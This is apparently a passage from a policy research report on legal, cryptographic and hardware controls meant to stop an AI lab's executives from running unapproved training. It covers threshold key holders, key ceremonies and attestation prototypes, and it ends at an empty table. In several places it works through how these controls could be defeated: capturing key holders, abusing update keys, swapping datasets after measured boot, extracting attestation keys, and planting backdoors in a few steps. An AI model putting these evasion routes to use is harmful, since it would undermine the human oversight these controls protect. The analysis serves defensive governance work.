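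The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. A company may search its own systems for its own purposes, but if it does so mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as a government agent and apply the amendment to its search. Several federal appeals courts have held that internet companies were not government agents when they chose to scan for child abuse images, even though the law required them to report any they found. Lu expects the same reasoning to protect a law that only required providers to report training runs they already know about. A law that required them to inspect training data would be riskier, because they don't do this now and have designed their services to prevent it.

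The Fourth Amendment protects information only where the customer can reasonably expect privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers have no such expectation for the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. Lu compares the dialed numbers to compute purchases and usage logs, which a provider needs to run its business. Lu considers encrypted files different because the customer deliberately hid them. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption does not create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language, which the amendment has not historically protected. Lu answers that a secret key is much harder to work out than a foreign language, and that the Supreme Court's later decisions on mobile phones considered how much sensitive information people now store digitally.

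If software flags a file and no employee looks at it, an official who opens the file may be conducting a new search that needs a warrant. Federal appeals courts disagree on this. A provider whose software automatically forwarded suspicious datasets to a regulator would face the same uncertainty.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Under the test that Lu expects courts to use, the government may require a business to disclose facts if they are uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. A requirement to report the time of a training run and the compute it used would probably pass. A requirement to assess whether the model could help with malicious activity might not, because the provider would have to make that judgement without seeing the data.

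Compulsory decryption tools are the hardest to justify. Courts have recognised some computer code as speech, and Lu argues that a provider forced to write a backdoor would contradict its own public promises of privacy. A court would then uphold the law only if it were narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Lu thinks a backdoor into all customers' data would fail that test, since few customers are training dangerous models and those with bad intentions could add their own encryption. This part of the argument is more contestable than the part about usage figures, because other scholars maintain that purely functional encryption software isn't protected speech.

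The government can most easily obtain chip-hours and job times, which reveal almost nothing about the data in a fine-tuning run. The data itself would show more about whether the run followed training-integrity rules, but it has the strongest protection. Lu suggests using privacy-preserving technology that reports only whether a customer is complying.

### What voluntary consent changes

The two amendments restrain the government, not private companies. If a lab, a provider and a private monitor voluntarily agree to checks, the constitutional objections largely disappear. The provider can write an attestation tool because it wants to offer the service, and the lab can give the monitor its dataset hashes because it has promised to.

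Consent also matters if the evidence later goes to the government, because officials don't need a warrant for a search that someone has voluntarily agreed to. Courts disagree on whether accepting a company's terms of service counts as consent. In *United States v. Bohannon*, a court held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a scan of his online folders by accepting terms that allowed it. In *United States v. Warshak*, an appeals court held that customers could still expect their emails to be private even though the provider's terms gave it access. The court in *United States v. DiTomasso* distinguished terms that mention law enforcement in passing from terms that clearly state the provider will actively assist it.

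A training control agreement could be much clearer than ordinary terms of service about what the provider may inspect, who receives the results and when the government may see them. The lab's lawyers would negotiate the agreement line by line, so the lab could hardly claim later that it hadn't understood its terms.

The lab's consent must be voluntary, however. If the government refused to license any lab that didn't sign, a court might decide that the agreement was compulsory and apply the constitutional limits again. Executives can also usually withdraw the lab's consent to future government searches, and officials would then need a warrant or some other legal basis. Executives could not so easily withdraw the provider's promise to the monitor, so an agreement that sends the evidence to a private monitor first is harder for them to stop than one that sends it directly to the government.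 The monitor can also still report what it has already found.

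## Cryptographic designs: dividing keys so that no executive can disable controls

A monitor with a contract still depends on the provider to keep its promise. Cryptography can remove some of that dependence. If a lab encrypts its weights so that decrypting them requires help from people outside the lab, an order from the chief executive isn't enough to start a job. The protection depends on who holds the keys, how many keyholders must act, and what happens when one loses a key or resigns.

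### Secret sharing and threshold signatures

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of dividing a key, called secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 6, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 6, such as *y* = 6 + 4*x*. Each holder receives one share, which is the line's height at *x* = 1, 2 or 3. The shares are therefore 10, 14 and 18. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 6. A line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere, so one holder can't find the key. If three holders should be required, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Requiring more holders takes more complicated curves. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a group with too few shares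 learns nothing about the key.

To use the key, the holders have to reassemble it on some machine. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key and use it again without the holders. The dealer that split the key has also seen all of it. If the lab's own staff run the dealer's machine or the one that reassembles the key, dividing the key may not stop the lab from using it alone.

With a threshold signature, the holders combine results instead of shares. Suppose signing a message means multiplying the key by a number computed from the message, here 5. The first two holders multiply their own shares by 5 and get 50 and 70. The line through those values crosses the axis at 30, which is 5 × 6, the correct signature, and neither holder has learned the key. In this toy version anyone could recover the key by dividing 30 by 5, so real schemes add fresh random numbers to hide it. The holders can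 also create their shares jointly, without a dealer, so that the complete key never exists in one place.

A simpler alternative gives each holder an ordinary private key and has the checking software count valid signatures. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) uses this method for robot software that a manufacturer, a customer and a regulator must all approve. It rejects FROST, a threshold signature scheme, because the signers' computers would have to exchange messages both to create the key and to sign. Separate signatures also show who approved what, whereas a FROST signature looks the same whichever holders took part. This matters if one holder might secretly be helping the lab's leaders.

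Signatures alone don't protect encrypted weights. Either each holder must keep a share of the decryption key, or a secure device must keep the whole key and release it only after counting enough signatures. In both cases, the machine that runs the job must also be unable to leak the decrypted weights.

### The keys that matter

| Key | Purpose | What lab leadership could do with sole control of it |
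|---|---|---|
| Weight-release key | Decrypts a checkpoint for an approved job | Fine-tune a frontier model privately |
| Code-approval key | Marks a training program as fit to run | Run a program that accepts unapproved data |
| Log-signing key | Proves that a log entry is genuine and unaltered | Forge the job log |
| Update key | Authorises changes to the control software | Remove or weaken all the other checks |

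The code-approval key should also cover the filters that screen training data. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could replace a good filter with a less accurate one, and they want several people to authorise every update.

People can't sign thousands of log entries a day, so a machine has to hold the log-signing key. The keyholders control that key indirectly, by approving the software on the machine.

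The update key can override the others because the control software decides which keys count, how many signatures a job needs and what gets logged. If four people must agree to release weights but two can change the software that checks for four signatures, two people are enough to release them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that an update can also change who approves later updates and how many votes those updates need. Leaders who won over enough key holders once could therefore replace the list of holders and keep control permanently.

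Key holders also need to know what they are signing. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a design that can require *M* of *N* authorised people to sign an AI system's rules. Each signer plugs a hardware key into a terminal, which hashes the rules, and the key signs the hash. The signature exposes any later tampering, but signers can't read the rules from the hash, so a terminal under the lab's control could display one set of rules and submit the hash of another. Key holders outside the lab therefore need their own terminals. For software, they also need to be able to build the program from its source code and check that its hash matches that of the version they are asked to approve.

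### An example with five holders

Suppose five people hold the update key, and two of them answer to lab leadership. With a threshold of three, the leaders need one outside holder to disable the control. With a threshold of four they need two. If they can capture each outside holder independently with probability 0.1, whether by bribery, threats or persuasion, their chances of success are:

- threshold 3: 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%
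- threshold 4: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or about 3%

A drawback of the higher threshold is that the two leadership holders can block a software change by refusing together, since the three outside holders can no longer make one by themselves. Leaders who had found a flaw in the control could then block the security patch that would fix it, without needing to disable the control.

| Holders | Threshold | Chance that leadership can disable the control | Can leadership block a change? | Lost keys the group can survive |
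|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 outside, 2 leadership | 3 | 27% | No | 2 |
| 3 outside, 2 leadership | 4 | 3% | Yes, if both refuse | 1 |
| 3 outside, 2 leadership | 5 | 0.1% | Yes, either can alone | 0 |
| 5 outside | 3 | 0.9% | No | 2 |

The last row shows that removing both leadership seats works better than raising the threshold. The leaders would have to capture three of five outsiders, they could not block a patch, and the group could still act after losing two keys. But a lab has good reason to resist, because three outsiders could impose rules that made its work impossible. A compromise might give the lab one seat and advance notice of every change. With one leadership holder, four outsiders and a threshold of three, the leaders' chance of getting enough keys is about 5%, and they still have no veto.

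### When holders are not independent

Both the 10% figure and the holders' independence are assumptions. The same event might compromise several holders at once if, for example, they all depend on fees from the lab, have the same lawyer, or face the same court order. Suppose each outside holder still has a 10% chance of capture, but half of that risk comes from a single event that captures all three. With a threshold of four, the leaders' chance of success doubles to nearly 6%. If the holders are always captured together, the chance is 10% for any threshold from three to five.

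The leaders' chance of success also grows over time. If the 10% is an annual risk and captured holders stay captured, that chance over five years is about 37% with a threshold of four and 79% with a threshold of three. Fixed terms for holders would help, provided that leadership doesn't choose their successors.

The failure of Multichain, a Singapore company whose service linked different cryptocurrency networks, shows how one person can end up controlling several keys. Its system divided control among several computers, or nodes. After Chinese police took away its chief executive in May 2023, the team contacted the node operators and learned that they had lost their access, according to the company's account quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). The company said all the servers were running under the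 chief executive's personal cloud account, and nobody else could log in.

On 7 July someone moved more than $127 million out of the service. *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Mohamed Faizal, 2024), a Singapore High Court judgment, records a customer's claim that the terms had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control". The companies did not defend the case, so the facts come mainly from the customer, and the judge made no finding on the companies' part in the transfers. But Multichain's statement about the cloud account still shows the weakness. If five respected outsiders all ran their signing software on servers that the lab administered, they would give no more protection than one executive.

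### How key ceremonies work

Organisations often use very valuable keys only at a ceremony, a scripted meeting in front of witnesses. A well-documented example is the root key-signing key of the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect false answers. The chain of signatures ends at the root key-signing key, which those computers are configured to trust. The non-profit ICANN manages this key through an affiliate.

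The key is stored in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key without revealing it. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, gives their locations as two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. RIPE NCC (2020), an organisation that allocates internet addresses, describes the main safeguards:

1. Two designated people must act together to open the secure room.
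2. Another designated person opens the safe that holds the module.
3. A second safe contains deposit boxes with smart cards, each assigned to a trusted community representative from outside the staff. The representatives keep the mechanical keys to their own boxes between ceremonies.
4. At least three representatives must supply their cards before the module can use the signing key.

Each module holds the whole signing key, and the arrangement divides only the cards that activate the module. ICANN keeps the building, the modules and the cards, while the representatives take home only the keys to the boxes. Their presence makes it much harder to use the signing key secretly, but ICANN could drill the boxes open without their consent.

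On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key signing ceremony, staff found a fault in a safe's security mechanism during maintenance. The ceremony was postponed, but IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said that the safe's contents were not at risk. Staff opened the safe on 15 February and arranged to hold the ceremony within hours, as Davies (2020) reported that evening. ICANN also had a complete backup site in Virginia.

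Then the pandemic stopped the representatives from travelling to the April ceremony. According to Domain Incite, four of them posted their box keys in tamper-evident bags to different employees, who would stand in for them while the representatives and independent auditors watched remotely. The Register (2020) reported that staff had also considered drilling open three boxes. They planned to produce nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible.

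Specialists disagreed about the plan. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the cards without the representatives would "shatter confidence" in the model. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that confidence should not depend on the representatives alone, because anyone can watch a ceremony and an outside firm audits the process. Davies also explained in the contingency notice that the sites had been designed so that staff could hold a ceremony alone after a disaster.

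ICANN used this fallback openly, and nothing suggests it wanted to misuse the key. But a lab's leaders might want such a fallback to run a secret job, and they would need only a convincing emergency to use it.

Commercial key ceremonies are a weaker model. Payment companies commonly load a master key into a security module in two or three parts, each known to a different employee. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, keep their root keys in offline modules and generate them in front of an auditor. These measures make it hard for one dishonest employee to steal a key, but if all the custodians work for the same company, an executive may be able to instruct or replace them all.

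### Lost keys and new holders

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members design such systems, could not recover an election result because one trustee had irretrievably lost his share of the decryption key. The association had divided the key among three trustees and required all three shares, so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. Its statement, which Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*, called the loss an "honest but unfortunate human mistake". Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reported that the association would switch to requiring two of the three shares, which tolerates one lost share but also allows two trustees to collude.

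A lab that lost access to its best model this way would lose far more than an election result, so its staff will want a backup. Storing a sealed copy of each share in a vault that only that share's holder can open keeps the key divided. But giving the lab's legal department a complete copy of the key reduces the threshold to one. Any recovery procedure that requires fewer people than the original threshold also weakens the control, because leaders who want to disable it will use the permitted route that needs the fewest people.

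Leaders could also gain the power to disable the control by choosing replacement key holders. Suppose they control two of five keys, outsiders hold the other three, and any three keys can disable the control. If one outsider resigns and the leaders appoint the successor, they can get the third key they need. They could encourage resignations by cutting fees or making the work unpleasant. It is safer to require as many holders to approve a replacement as to approve a change to the control software, and to have an independent body supply the candidates. This can cause deadlock if several outsiders leave at once. If four holders must approve each replacement, for example, two vacancies would leave too few holders to appoint anyone. To avoid this, each outside holder could name a deputy, whom the whole group approves before there is a vacancy.

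Former holders may also keep their shares. If each holder has a separate signing key, the group can remove a former holder from the list. With secret sharing, the remaining holders can switch to a new curve that crosses the axis at the same point, so that old shares don't work with new ones. But enough former holders could still pool their old shares and recover the key, so the lab must eventually change the key and re-encrypt the weights.

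Changing a key that many devices rely on can take a long time. *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (CircleID, 2017) reports that ICANN planned to replace the DNS root key for the first time on 11 October 2017 but announced a postponement two weeks beforehand. *Root Zone KSK Rollover update* (Arends, 2019) reports that the change took place exactly a year after the original date. Computers around the world needed the new key before it came into use. A lab has fewer machines and manages them centrally, so it should be able to change a key faster, but its own staff would have to install the new one.

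### Emergencies and software updates

Outside key holders, like the monitor in a training control agreement, would need to be on call for emergencies. The lab can reduce urgent requests by letting staff take some actions alone, such as stopping a job or restoring an approved model to service, since neither creates a model that the holders have not approved. Restoring an older version of the control software would still need the holders' approval, because it could bring back a flaw that a later version had fixed.

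Updates are a recurring problem because software needs patches for as long as it is in use. The most detailed proposals for sharing control over updates come from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are proposed additions to AI chips in which a small processor, inside an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering, checks the chip's work against a set of rules. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept new rules only with signatures from *k* of *n* parties. Replacing all the software might require a large majority, while changing one setting within a fixed range might require a smaller one. For a training control, three key holders might be able to raise the number of reviewers for a dataset, while four would have to approve new code.

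A signed patch is useless if the lab doesn't install it. Petrie and Aarne suggest designing chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a licence that specifies the oldest software version allowed. With three-month licences, a lab's leaders could keep using a flawed version for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but create more work for operators.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar system for treaties between states. All approvers must sign any change to the rules, and each version of the rules expires after a set period, such as three months. A smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current version, so no single state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

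The extension protects states from one another, but in the five-holder example it could help the lab's leaders. Suppose a change needs four signatures and an extension needs three. The leaders could block a patch and then persuade one outside holder to extend the flawed version, which brings their chance of success back to 27%. If extensions also needed four signatures, blocking the patch would eventually stop the lab's own chips, which the leaders would probably not want. But any two outside holders could then stop the lab too.

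A key holder might also sign the new version in public and secretly sign an extension of the old one. The treaty study suggests making each holder sign with a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting approvals, though it leaves the details to further research.

When approvals lapse, chips could fall back on a restricted set of rules instead of shutting down. The study suggests that they could always allow some approved work, such as running models the approvers have confirmed to be safe. A lab in a dispute with its keyholders could then keep serving customers but could not train models, so the keyholders would be under less pressure to give in. The study describes such a fallback as very hard to build into early versions. Petrie and Aarne add that if nobody can revoke the fallback, nobody can force users to fix a flaw in it.

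All these schemes need a machine that blocks unsigned software even when its owner wants to install it. Existing chips with secure boot load only firmware signed by the chipmaker. Normally only the chipmaker holds the signing key, so it could replace the program that counts the keyholders' signatures without their approval.

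## Prototype measurements: how far hardware attestation of training has come

Today's AI chips cannot count keyholders' signatures, but some can prove to an outside party which software a server has started. That party can then decide whether to send the server a decryption key. Some Intel and AMD main processors can provide this proof, and so can some Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Several research teams have tested, mostly on single servers, whether this hardware can record or restrict what happens during training.

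### One attested job, step by step

Suppose a lab keeps its checkpoints encrypted, an outside monitor holds the decryption key, and a researcher wants to fine-tune one checkpoint with an approved program. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe a sequence that would suit this case, for a server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU:

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete operating system running inside a trusted execution environment. As it boots, the processor hashes the firmware, and the firmware hashes the operating system. Engineers call these hashes measurements and the whole step measured boot.
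2. The processor puts the measurements into a report. A separate Intel program signs the report with a key that Intel has certified.
3. The virtual machine sends the GPU a new random number. The GPU returns the number together with measurements of its own firmware and configuration. It signs them with a key that an identity key built into the chip vouches for. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
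4. A program called the verifier checks the signatures, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
5. If everything matches, the verifier gives the virtual machine a signing key. A module in the operating system then hashes the training program and signs the hash. If the verifier's policy allows that program, it releases the decryption key.

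In the published design, the customer writes the policy. To restrain a lab's leaders, the monitor would have to write the policy and run the verifier itself.

The signatures establish only that the processor and GPU are genuine, that the GPU has its protection switched on, and that the firmware, operating system and training program have particular hashes. The monitor has to trust Intel and Nvidia for all of this. The signed reports don't identify the dataset, the scoring system or the person who ordered the job.

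The sequence is fast enough for even the shortest training jobs. Over 100 trials, Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds for the processor and GPU, plus 0.015 seconds for the program. But they skipped the check on the server's signatures, because Intel's standard software could not verify signatures from their pre-production model. They also skipped any GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognise. Their test is therefore good evidence about speed, but it doesn't show that the complete chain of checks works.

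### What a launch measurement leaves out

A measurement taken at launch covers the software present at that point, but a training program normally reads its data and settings from files afterwards. An executive could therefore replace an approved dataset with another without changing the server's measurements.

Hashing the files just before the job starts doesn't fully solve this. Large datasets don't fit in the server's protected memory, so the program leaves them on disk and reads each record when it needs it. Whoever controls the disk could present the approved file for hashing and then swap in a different one before training begins.

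People can also interfere with a virtual machine after launch. Many data centres manage their machines with a system called Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that its administrators can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. Doing so would not change the launch measurements. For this reason, their design releases keys only to the measured training program, and they disabled the operating system's functions for copying the contents of memory. At a lab, the administrators work for the executives whom the control is supposed to restrain, so a design that trusted everyone with access to the virtual machine would offer little protection.

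### Signing the data and settings

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures data and settings as the training program uses them. The prototype ran on a server with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100.

For a training run, the prototype software hashes the settings, the model's architecture, the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens), the dataset and the finished weights. For fine-tuning, it also hashes the starting model and any adapter. The processor then signs the hashes along with its own measurements. A monitor can check the hashes against a list of approved datasets and settings without seeing the files. If the lab later proves which model answered a question, the monitor can link that model to the signed record of its training.

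For a small dataset, the program loads the whole file into protected memory, where nobody outside can change it, and hashes it once. The dataset in the fine-tuning tests had about 52,000 examples and took up less than 90 megabytes. A program could check a post-training dataset of that size against the approved list within seconds.

Datasets that stay on disk need a different kind of hash, because training programs read records in random order and an ordinary hash depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues turn each record *d*, together with its position in the dataset, into a large number *h*, and multiply the numbers:

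dataset hash = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*), keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order. If three records produce 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6. If someone alters the second record so that it produces 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. Many different datasets would share a remainder with a prime this small, so the real system uses a prime 2,048 binary digits long. Including each record's position in the calculation exposes a disk that returns a different record from the one the program requested.

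This method has two drawbacks for enforcement. The program must read every record exactly once, although a Merkle tree could allow partial reading with some overhead. And the hash isn't complete until the program has read the last record, so a monitor learns about a swapped record only after the model has trained on it. The monitor could still refuse to approve the finished model for release.

Hashing a record from disk took about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of the model. Training GPT-2, the small model in the full training test, took 43 milliseconds per record, and fine-tuning larger models took between 197 and 376 milliseconds. Hashing therefore took the least time relative to training for the larger models.

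Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the server's software and disk and wants to produce false evidence about a model, a description that fits lab leadership fairly well. They used a program for analysing security protocols to confirm that such an attacker could not forge the evidence. Their analysis assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as intended, and it excludes physical attacks and attackers who stop the system from running. A lab's leaders could stop the system with one instruction, unless a monitor then withheld the checkpoint's decryption key.

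### Checking ordinary GPUs from a protected processor

Many GPUs in use have no protected mode. Two prototypes run the training on such GPUs and check their work in a trusted execution environment on the main processor.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, AFTune, designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see. The company divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model for a few training steps. It saves the values that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes. After the run, the customer picks some blocks, and the protected processor repeats only those and compares the results with the saved values, allowing for rounding.

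This is a form of replay, but the small blocks fit into a protected processor's limited memory, while a whole frontier model would not. The weights also never leave the cloud company's machines, and the customer learns only whether the checks passed. Jin and colleagues tested AFTune on real protected processors with several open models and report that it slows training only slightly. They assume that the cloud company is dishonest and the customer is honest. To use the design against a lab's leaders, the lab would have to take the cloud company's role, and the monitor would have to take the customer's role, including the right to specify the data and settings.

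The monitor would have to choose carefully which blocks to check. Suppose a model has 80 layers and trains for 3,000 steps, and each block covers four layers and three steps, making 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 blocks. If an executive replaces the training data for one group of three steps, the middle layers will still correctly process what they receive, so the swap should show up mainly in the block where the text enters the model. Checking 200 random blocks would give the monitor a 1% chance of including that block. Checking 200 of the 1,000 entry blocks would raise the chance to 20%, and checking all 1,000 would require repeating only a twentieth of the training. The monitor would still need some random checks on the other blocks, or an executive could tamper with the weights there undetected.

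The second prototype assumes that the company training the model is the one cheating, which is closer to the problem of lab leadership. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) wanted to verify the use of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. The trainer caps each record's adjustment to the weights and then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might leave it out while telling regulators it had complied.

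In this design, ordinary GPUs calculate the adjustments to the weights. The protected processor keeps the official copy of the weights, adds the noise, and recalculates a random sample of the GPUs' work to check it. Running all the training on the protected processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training on GPUs. Checking only a sample added between 4.4% and 14.9% to the training time.

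Ge and colleagues' checker has to accept small rounding differences, so a cheat could hide a small manipulation in every step. To limit this, the checker keeps a running total of the differences it has accepted and rejects the run if the total becomes too large. A monitor who replays parts of a lab's training could do the same.

Rare cheating is harder to catch. A processor that checked 5% of steps would have a 92% chance of catching a company that cheated on 50 steps, but only a 23% chance if it cheated on five. Ge and colleagues argue that rare cheating hardly benefits a company that wants to avoid the noise. In their simulated attacks, fewer than 50 dishonest steps, or less than 1% of the run, improved the model little or not at all. They don't claim this for every attack, and it probably doesn't hold for secret loyalties, because someone planting a backdoor wants a particular behaviour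 rather than better accuracy and might need only a few steps. The finding also may not carry over to ordinary training, which lacks the cap on each record's influence.

VerifiableFL is designed for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Chantasantitam and colleagues say it uses integrity-only enclaves, which produce signed evidence of the data going in and out without trying to keep that data secret, and that it was not designed for generative models or for datasets too large for protected memory. Such evidence could show that a lab had followed its rules, but integrity-only enclaves could not enforce a rule on who may load a checkpoint, because that requires the machine to keep the decrypted weights secret from the lab's own staff.

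### How much protection slows the work

Secrecy and signed evidence both slow computation, and the published figures use different baselines. Chantasantitam and colleagues compared their system with the same protected server without the hashing, so their percentages exclude the slowdown from the protection itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured that slowdown for both training and inference. They ran each test with protection on and off, using a server with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs.

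| Source | Protected hardware | Test | Slowdown | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel processor, one H100 | Training a 124-million-parameter model | 0.01% with data in memory, 5.6% with data on disk | Protected server without hashing |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel processor, one H100 | Fine-tuning models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters with adapters | 0.1% to 2.3% | Protected server without hashing |
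| Ge and colleagues | Main processor only | Private training of language models on ordinary GPUs | 4.4% to 14.9% | The same training without checks |
| Schambach and colleagues | Intel processor, one H200 | Inference with an 8-billion-parameter model | 35% to 63% lower output | Unprotected server |
| Asad and Grunseid | Intel processor, eight B200s | Training models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 11% to 13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | Unprotected server |
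| Asad and Grunseid | Intel processor, four or eight B200s | Inference with a 229-billion-parameter model, well configured | About 1.5% to 3% | Unprotected server |

Software probably explains much of the large gap between the two inference results. On a single B200 with standard software, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34% to 39%, similar to the H200 result. Protection forced the GPU to wait while the server copied each new token through an encrypted buffer. When modified software did the copying in the background, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1%.

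Inference matters here because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a very large number of answers. The performance loss is smallest for long answers. In one series of tests on eight GPUs, it fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048.

The training slowdown is harder to reduce with software. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypting the traffic between GPUs, but that explanation may be incomplete. In their direct tests, encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by at most about 18%, which would make each transfer take about 22% longer. Even a server that did nothing but transfer data would then slow down by less than the 24% they measured with 8-bit numbers. Small messages took about four times as long to arrive, which could account for some of the difference. Until someone explains the difference, the figures are an uncertain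 guide to larger machines. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in showing that protection causes little slowdown, though the training results do not help its case.

A 13% slowdown would extend a 90-day pre-training run to about 102 days, which would give executives a reasonable case for an exemption. Their case would be weaker for post-training, because the 22-minute fine-tuning job described earlier would take about 25 minutes.

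Protection also changes what a compute provider can observe. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's detailed profiling tools turn off in protected mode to avoid leaking secrets. They could still read power consumption, which fell slightly when the protected GPU worked almost as fast as an unprotected one, and by about a fifth in a test where standard software kept the GPU waiting. A provider could therefore still classify workloads by their power use, but would probably have to retrain its classifier on protected machines.

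### One server, one rack and a cluster

Sources disagree on whether confidential computing works across several GPUs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated that current GPUs did not yet support it. The Blackwell tests, dated June 2026, ran protected training on eight GPUs and measured the encrypted links between them.

The conflicting statements mostly refer to different generations of chip. The April paper took its statement from an earlier report on flexHEGs and applied it to the H100, part of Nvidia's older Hopper generation. It also noted that Nvidia had suggested adding support in the next generation, Blackwell. Similarly, Ge and colleagues describe full support as limited to the most recent platforms, such as the B200. The H100 and H200 have a protected mode but pass data through slow encrypted buffers, and older chips such as the A100 have no protected mode.

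Researchers have shown that protected training is practical on a single server with eight GPUs, which is enough for some of the jobs that worry people most. Eight B200s have nearly 1,500 gigabytes of usable memory in total, more than ten times what the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up. Small fine-tuning jobs, which are almost invisible to compute oversight, are therefore the easiest to run under attestation. A trillion-parameter model's two terabytes of weights would not fit, so the lab would have to compress the model or use more than one server.

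Nvidia also sells racks that connect 72 GPUs with the same kind of fast links that join the eight GPUs in a smaller server. It has advertised the version with Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, as extending confidential computing to all the processors, GPUs and links in the rack. If this works as advertised, a lab could post-train much larger models inside one protected system. None of the measurements above tested a rack, so the slowdown is unknown, and Nvidia is still the only source for the claim.

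Frontier pre-training needs thousands of servers, and the evidence does not extend to that scale. Checking each server's reports would be easier than moving data between servers. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 eight-GPU servers, each of which could complete its attestation in a second or two. In ordinary training, a network card reads a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that current Nvidia GPUs block this in protected mode, so data has to pass through each server's main processor, using the same slow encrypted buffers. They measured speeds of about 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second on that path, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 on an unprotected server.

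Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, but a rough calculation shows how much the encrypted buffers could slow it. The 41-billion-parameter model in their training test has 82 gigabytes of gradients (the adjustments that servers exchange after each step), at two bytes per gradient. If each of the eight GPUs sent an eighth of them to another server, the transfer would take 0.2 seconds at the unprotected speed and between one and three seconds through the buffers. A training step took about 14 seconds without protection. Large runs exchange data many times among many servers, although good software can do some of the transfers during other work. Asad and Grunseid expect a new standard to remove the detour through the buffers by connecting devices directly to a protected virtual machine, but both the GPU and the network card would have to support it.

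Signed evidence also has to work across a cluster. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each server could hash its own share of the dataset, and a verifier could multiply the hashes to get the hash of the whole dataset. They leave open what happens if some servers are corrupt. A monitor would also need proof that each server exchanged gradients only with other attested servers. Otherwise, an unapproved machine could send in gradients computed from unhashed data.

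All the GPU results above come from Nvidia hardware, and labs that train on other accelerators have fewer options. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design. Jin and colleagues describe protection on other accelerators as inconsistent. AMD's SEV-SNP, a counterpart to Intel's technology, mostly attests the main processor, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Spot checks from a protected processor might suit these labs better because they don't require the accelerator to have a protected mode, but the checker would still have to reproduce the accelerator's arithmetic closely enough to tell rounding differences from tampering.

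### Physical access

Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated some trusted hardware. The prototypes provide little evidence that they would withstand such attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider, and Jin and colleagues exclude all attacks on the protected processor. Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who can probe the server's memory, but their experiments measured speed and did not include an attack. Asad and Grunseid did not test security.

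The danger is greatest where the lab houses the machines itself. In a rented data centre, the provider controls the doors, cameras and maintenance staff, so the lab's executives would need help from someone at the provider. In their own building, they could send trusted technicians to a server and keep everyone else out until the work was done. If the technicians extracted a key that signs attestation reports, the lab could run any program and still send the monitor valid signatures. One compromised server out of thousands might be enough for a small fine-tuning job.

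A monitor could reduce this risk by listing the individual chips in a building the lab does not control and releasing decryption keys only to those chips. Because attestation identifies the device, the verifier could reject reports from any other chip. The lab would then have to do its most sensitive post-training on rented machines, even if it did everything else on its own machines.

### Maturity of the technology

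| Capability | What researchers have demonstrated | Commercially available? | Frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|
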